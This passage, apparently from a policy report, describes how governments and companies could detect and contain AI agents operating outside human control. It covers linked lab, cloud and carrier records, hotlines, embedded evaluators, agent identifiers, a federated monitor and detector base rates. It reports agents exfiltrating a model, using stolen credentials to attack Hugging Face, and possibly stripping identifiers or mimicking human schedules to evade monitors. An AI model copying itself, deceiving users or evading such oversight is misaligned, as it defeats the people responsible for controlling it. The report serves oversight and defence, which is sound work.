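The same gap can appear even when customers use the model locally. A laboratory might store customers' prompts in Australia but keep its security alerts and internal investigations in California. It might also run the model on Australian machines without giving anyone there the means to copy or test it. An investigator who needs to rerun the exact version of the model could start with the customer's prompts, but would also need access to that version.

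Australia's cybersecurity agencies have suggested a different kind of localisation, in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would train frontier models in Australia to give the government "access and influence". This would put at least some developers' records, machines and staff within reach of Australian law, but a company could still run its riskiest tests elsewhere. Both companies have told the inquiry that Australia would need to change its copyright law to attract such training, and Australian artists and publishers strongly oppose that change.

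Placing duties on the company instead of the data would be cheaper. The government could require any laboratory that sells services in Australia to report an incident within a fixed time, preserve the transcripts and let an approved evaluator read them, wherever they are stored. These duties would have covered the Medicare agent if Parliament had written them to include internal tests that affect Australian systems. The government's list of possible obligations includes rapid notification and independent evaluation, but not preserving transcripts or handing them over.

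A country's power to enforce such a duty depends on its leverage over the company. Australia could fine a laboratory's local subsidiary or restrict its sales, which might persuade OpenAI but would have little effect on a developer with no Australian business. If dozens of countries each wrote their own rules, a laboratory would have to meet many different deadlines in the first days of an incident, when its investigators are busiest. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, but neither, as reported, committed to giving Australia the transcripts.

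## Proposals to connect laboratory, cloud and network records before a crisis

A legal demand usually goes to one company at a time, often after the danger has passed. Several research groups want governments and companies to arrange in advance how they will share what they know. Some of their proposals would connect people, for example through an emergency hotline, while others would connect the records.

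Network-aware AI governance is of the second kind: oversight that draws on the linked records of laboratories, cloud providers and network operators, not just on the model developer. The phrase does not appear to have a settled definition, and the main proposals go by other names. It is easy to confuse with rules for the AI that telephone companies use to run their networks.

Goemans and colleagues make a related argument that governments should look beyond the model to the systems people build on it, the organisations that supply it, the agents that act through it and the cloud services that run it. A test before release can miss abilities that a model gains later, for example when users give it restricted data that the developer never had. Network-aware governance adds carriers to this list, because their records matter most when an agent moves from one company's machines to another's.

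### Following one alert

An invented case shows what linked records could add. A design firm in Denver uses an AI agent from an American laboratory to manage its servers, which hold a 200-gigabyte AI model. At 02:14:07 on a Sunday, a monitor at the laboratory flags a command the agent has issued to copy the model to a machine at 203.0.113.40, an address nobody at the firm has ever mentioned.

The laboratory can see the firm's account, the agent's instructions and the command. The instructions do not include making a copy. But the command started a background program on the firm's server, so the transcript does not show whether the copying finished.

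Public routing data show that the address belongs to a cloud provider. The provider's logs show that it assigned the address at 02:13:40 to a machine with eight AI chips, rented through an account opened that night with a dentist's credit card. The machine is still running. Officials now know which machine to ask the provider to switch off, but they do not know what is on it.

A carrier's flow records show about 200 gigabytes moving from the firm to that machine between 02:16 and 02:49 on a Sunday morning. The machine then connected to four other addresses in two countries. The volume suggests that the whole model arrived, and investigators can look next at the four addresses. Separately, the laboratory's records would show only an attempt to copy the model, the cloud provider's only a new customer, and the carrier's only a large transfer.

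The match depends on accurate clocks. Suppose the laboratory's clock was 90 seconds slow, so its log put the command at 02:12:37. An accounting firm still held the address then and didn't give it up until 02:13:10. The cloud provider would look up the wrong time and name an innocent customer. Investigators could correct the error if both companies had recorded the same earlier event. Suppose the agent had also downloaded a file from the provider that night, which the laboratory logged at 01:10:00 and the provider at 01:11:30. Investigators could then match the records by adding 90 seconds to the laboratory's times, without needing to know which clock was right.

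The companies' identifiers don't match either. The laboratory has an account number, the provider has a machine number and the carrier has neither, so only the address and the time connect all three sets of records. If the agent had sent the files through a relay, investigators would need the relay's records too. A shared address or a sampled flow record could prevent investigators from linking the records.

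The Denver firm could give permission at once for the laboratory to share its prompts, but the person behind the cloud account wouldn't. Under US law, the laboratory and the cloud provider might be able to compare account details before an official could see them. Officials would normally need a criminal investigation to get the flow records. The misused credit card would give the police a crime to investigate, but they might not have one if the agent had paid through the firm's own account.

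### Knowing whom to call

All of this would be slow if the laboratory had to search for the right person at the cloud provider outside working hours. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency channels between AI companies and governments, and between the companies themselves, built around existing safety institutes and industry associations. For governments, they suggest a hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

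They would also include energy, mining and telecommunications firms, because these firms are exposed to supply-chain shocks and an energy shortage could coincide with a software flaw that many companies share. They do not propose that carriers hand over flow records, but an official who already had a contact at the carrier could request those records much sooner.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare emergency powers that would take effect under conditions the law defines in advance. Officials could then request data rapidly on reasonable grounds and temporarily restrict a company's operations. Judicial limits and transparency rules would guard against misuse.

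Wilkinson and colleagues base their evidence partly on WannaCry, the ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. Informal contacts between officials and private experts helped information move, and the newly created National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worked because the crisis was narrow enough for experts to manage without negotiations between political leaders, which might not be true of a runaway agent operating in several countries.

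People on a hotline also pass on only what they recognise as important. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before they realised that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

An information-sharing body for the sector might have shortened that delay. Banks and other industries have used such bodies for years to exchange technical signs of an attack, such as malicious addresses or pieces of code. When one member reports a sign, the others search their own systems for it. As soon as Hugging Face found the details of the storage account that the attackers used, it could have circulated those details. OpenAI could then have searched its logs without first suspecting its own agents.

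In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. They ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services. One of those companies sells security testing, so this is a bigger reason to doubt the paper's support for testing than its support for information sharing.

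The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance because it protects models from thieves, but the same protection would stop the cloud provider in the Denver case from checking what the agent had copied. Shared warnings also have limits, because an agent can open a new storage account in seconds and make the old address useless.

Somebody in government also has to receive the warning. Nobody opened OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach for about 36 hours. Mengesha and colleagues propose naming in advance a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and, where possible, the responsible office. Governments would also check which of their contacts at laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response.

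This advice comes from capability-based planning, which defence and disaster planners use when they can't predict the next emergency. They write varied scenarios and ask which government abilities would help in many of them. Mengesha and colleagues cover four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anybody intended the harm, which gives up to eight combinations.

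For each ability and scenario, they asked whether the scenario called for the ability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the ability's effectiveness and side effects. They judged that 12 of the 13 abilities they assessed would generally need preparation.

Coordination ranked near the top under most of their decision rules, so they would fix it first. But when they counted only abilities that would change the course of a crisis without serious side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a model already in use. The figures are only illustrative, but the difference makes sense because a lead institution helps in almost any emergency and seldom ends one by itself.

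Britain has a national programme for testing its emergency capabilities, and its 2026 assessment covered 23 of them. Yet even there, Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators working in a laboratory could see the most detailed records without waiting for a report. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September 2026 to giving such evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

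A permanent evaluator would be a considerable change from the three short visits OpenAI allowed after the attack on Hugging Face. It could notice a problem before anyone outside was harmed and would learn which records existed.

Access to records does not guarantee understanding. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs before the attack and did not grasp their significance. An outsider with no stake in keeping the tests running might have asked better questions, or might have missed the signs too.

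Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned about authority. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the activity in time to change the outcome. They say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose eventually giving an outside supervisor that power, first by contract and then by law, and note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks.

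The September commitments therefore address only part of the problem, and each covers one laboratory. In the Denver case, an embedded evaluator could have read the transcript within minutes but would have needed the cloud provider's help to find the machine.

### Agent identifiers

The Denver investigators had to rely on an address and a time because the agent carried no label that all the companies recognised. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper on tracking agents, proposed such a label, called an identifier. It could be a short code attached to each request an agent makes, with a digital signature to show who issued it. A website that saw suspicious activity could send the code to the issuer, which would find the session and account behind the request.

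Bollinger and colleagues note that systems with several agents already use identifiers to track which one is communicating. They suggest that the industry explore similar markers so that outside services can recognize messages from an AI model. Wider use of these markers would help victims most. A carrier generally couldn't read a marker inside an encrypted request.

Identifiers work best for agents that are behaving as their developers intended. An agent trying to avoid detection could remove its identifying code or use another agent's, much as OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials. A missing code would be weak evidence of evasion while most software had none. The laboratory could make removal harder by attaching the code outside the agent's sandbox, at a point that all its traffic had to pass through. This would fail if the agent found another way out.

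A permanent code would also let websites track a user's agent from site to site. The issuer could prevent this by giving each session a new code that only the issuer can trace to an account. Investigators would then depend on the issuer's records again, but they could ask for the account behind a specific code.

### A monitor that no single government controls

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Bollinger and colleagues published a plan for an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. They drew on 14 interviews with people from fields that seldom work together, such as AI engineering and human-rights investigation. They identified 12 traces that such a system might leave and rated five as highly informative.

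| Trace | How practical it is to find | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' published transcripts of deceptive or disobedient behaviour | High | Anyone |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than its goal requires | High | Victims and deployers |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | Network operators and inference providers |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | Laboratories and deployers |
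| Unexpected connections, or copies on new machines | Low from public sources, high with regulatory access | Cloud providers and network operators |

The practicality ratings are the paper's own. The other seven traces include purchasing records, leaked passwords in public code and entries in incident databases. The paper gives the least weight to round-the-clock activity, because an agent can easily imitate a human working week.

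The proposals particularly emphasise traffic to inference providers. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that a frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips. Few companies can supply that on a large scale, so an agent without its own chips has to contact one of them whenever it needs the model to reason. The director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

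One expert's judgement is limited evidence for this. Only four of the interviews informed the paper's chapter on infrastructure, and other interviewees were doubtful. A software engineer thought it would be futile to look for technical differences between agents and people. A security engineer, describing years of attempts to detect abnormal behaviour automatically, said "we never really succeeded at that". Bollinger and colleagues accept that traffic volume is a poor signal, because ordinary software developers now generate so much traffic. Only an unusual scale or time of day might stand out.

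They also say that outsiders could monitor this traffic without privileged access. This is hard to accept, because OpenAI and the machines' internet providers can see which machines are contacting OpenAI, but a university researcher cannot.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. OpenAI was running both the agents and their models, so the agents' requests to the models probably never crossed a public carrier's network. Even with the best equipment, someone monitoring customers' connections to OpenAI would have seen nothing unusual.

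Bollinger and colleagues admit that the most diagnostic records are closed to outsiders. One of their interviewees thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

The proposed monitor would be *federated*, meaning that governments, safety institutes, universities and civil-society groups would each do some of the work and share their findings. It would warn of danger but would not regulate companies or manage a crisis. It would have no legal power to demand records, so safety institutes would obtain some of them through their existing relationships with laboratories.

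They suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two to three years, mostly from charitable foundations, with a limit on any one funder's share. They would let laboratories provide access to models and computing power under strict agreements, but warn that a monitor dependent on a laboratory's computers could not judge that laboratory independently.

A small part of this already exists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted online. Bollinger and colleagues report that it found 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or evading safeguards, in more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, though some of that increase could reflect more people using agents or posting about them. The observatory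 shows that outsiders can find misbehaviour on a large scale without a company's permission, but its records of conversations are not evidence that systems were operating outside human control.

### Ten dangerous workloads among ten million

Suppose a monitor has all the traffic data it needs and watches 10 million workloads (separate jobs run by agents or other AI programs), 10 of which are dangerous. Its detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous workloads and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and they are more favorable than the results of Li and colleagues' tests.

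**True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9**

**False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000**

The monitor would catch about 10 dangerous workloads and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. At half an hour each, checking the alerts would take about 5,000 hours. That would occupy 125 analysts for a week, during which an agent could do a great deal.

Catching more of the dangerous workloads would hardly raise the share of alerts that are genuine. Lowering the false-alarm rate would raise it much more. For half the alerts to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless workload in a million.

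Linked records could provide a second test. Suppose the monitor checks every alert against cloud records, using a test that again catches 99 percent of dangerous workloads but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. About 10 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so one in 11 would be real. A small team could check those in a day or two.

This works only if the two tests wrongly flag different customers. A security company testing its clients' defences might look dangerous in both its network traffic and its use of rented machines. If most of the false alarms came from customers like that, the second test would remove few of them.

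Investigators can also start with an incident instead of searching everywhere. Suppose a hospital reports an attack, and its logs show that 1,000 workloads, one of them the attacker's, contacted it at about the right time. The original detector would probably catch the attacker's workload and raise about one false alarm, so each alert would have roughly an even chance of being right. Alerts are more reliable here only because the hospital's logs exclude almost all of the 10 million workloads.

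### Searching without building an archive

The base-rate problem also threatens privacy, because each of the 10,000 false alarms could lead an official to examine the affairs of an innocent person or business. Records of when somebody contacts a legal or medical AI service can reveal something they would rather keep private, even if the records omit what was said. A permanent system linking accounts, machines and connections would contain this information about almost everyone who uses AI.

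The main alternative is to leave the records with their custodians and ask the custodians narrow questions. In the Denver case, an official could ask the cloud provider which account had a given address at a given minute, then ask the carrier where the machine at that address had connected during the next hour. Each company would search its own logs and return only the match. Chocron and colleagues proposed a tracing scheme that works similarly.

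Replacing each IP address with a hash before companies compare lists would add little protection by itself. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the most common type, so a computer could hash every one and match the results against a list. The companies would need a secret key or a more elaborate method that reveals only the entries their lists share.

Narrow questions also make commercial secrecy easier to manage. A cloud provider doesn't want competitors to see its customer list, and a laboratory doesn't want rivals to read its transcripts. OpenAI, for example, might hesitate to send details of a runaway agent to Google's cloud business. A neutral office could pass on the address and time without saying which laboratory had asked. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymised or aggregated reports where competition prevents fuller sharing. Such reports could reveal a trend but not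 which machine to switch off.

Bollinger and colleagues warn that their monitor would attract human attackers, and perhaps AI systems trying to avoid detection. If companies keep their own records, there is no central store to attack, but the system for sending questions becomes a target instead. An intruder who could forge an official request might get answers from every company. The danger is realistic, since Salt Typhoon broke into American carriers' wiretap systems. Companies would need safeguards like those in Chocron and colleagues' scheme, and a log of requests that the requesting office could not alter.

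Somebody must also decide when officials may use such a system. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to make the rule during a panic. An AI incident is harder to measure than a share price. A trigger might require a confirmed break-in and evidence that the agent was still active, but people could dispute both. Mengesha and colleagues observe that disagreement over whether somebody has crossed a threshold can prevent action. If the trigger also required proof of serious harm, officials would often get the records too late.

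Separating preservation from disclosure would ease this conflict. As soon as the laboratory raised the alert, all three companies could preserve the relevant records and look for a match. A judge or another independent official on duty would then decide whether the government could see the result. A mistaken alert would take up some of the companies' storage and staff time, but the customer's details would stay private. The cloud provider could suspend the machine under its own terms of service while the decision was pending.

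After the emergency, the public should be able to learn how officials used the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful rule for decisions about AI: a government may classify what a record contains but never the fact that it exists. Applying that rule here would mean publishing the number of searches, how many found the right account and how many exposed an innocent customer. Investigators could delay the details while an attack continued, but without a fixed publication date they would have a strong incentive to keep delaying.

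None of these safeguards would help much with an agent running on its owner's own machines. Bollinger and colleagues find that such an agent leaves almost no outside traces. They cite a study of 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face, which users had downloaded 43.1 million times. The modified models complied with 80 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for the originals.

One interviewee considered models that run on computers costing less than $5,000 too weak to be a serious concern. That may not remain true as small models improve. Reports from people who encounter an agent running on such a computer might then be the only outside sign that it exists.

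### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Coverage | Independence from AI companies | Intrusion | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency channels | Minutes, once somebody recognises the danger | Organisations on the contact list | Low | Low | Yes, in cybersecurity and diplomacy |
| Information-sharing bodies | Hours, if members search promptly | All members, for known signs | Low to medium | Low | Yes, in other industries |
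| Lead institutions | Saves time in any response | None without other records | High | Very low | Yes, for other emergencies; only a small pilot study for AI |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially immediate | One laboratory each | Depends on the contract | High within the laboratory | Two laboratories have promised it; outsiders have made shorter visits |
| Agent identifiers | Immediate when the code is present | Agents that keep their codes | Depends on the issuer | Medium | Yes, within some systems of several agents |
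| Federated monitor | Probably days or longer | Broad but shallow | High, if its funding is varied | Low with public sources, high with traffic data | Only the collection of public transcripts |
| Narrow questions to several custodians | Hours, with a judge on duty | Customers of the companies taking part | Medium | Low to medium | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence directly |

The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested these designs against one another. The faster designs mostly depend on a company recognising the problem and being willing to disclose it. The federated monitor depends least on the companies, but without legal powers it would have the least access to the information that matters in the first hours.

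Naming lead institutions and emergency contacts is the easiest first step, because it costs little and exposes nobody's records. Companies could also agree to keep their clocks accurate and use a common format for requests, without sharing any customer data. Monitoring all traffic to inference providers is much harder to justify. It would intrude on millions of people, and neither the interviews nor the published tests suggest that it would find a dangerous agent without also raising thousands of false alarms.

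Questioning several custodians is an option between these extremes, and governments could test it before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend practice exercises, and the Denver case would make a reasonable one. Officials could plant a harmless agent on a rented machine, give a laboratory the first alert and measure how long the three companies take to find the machine. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop an AI system is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it, so the exercise should end with the cloud provider switching the machine off.
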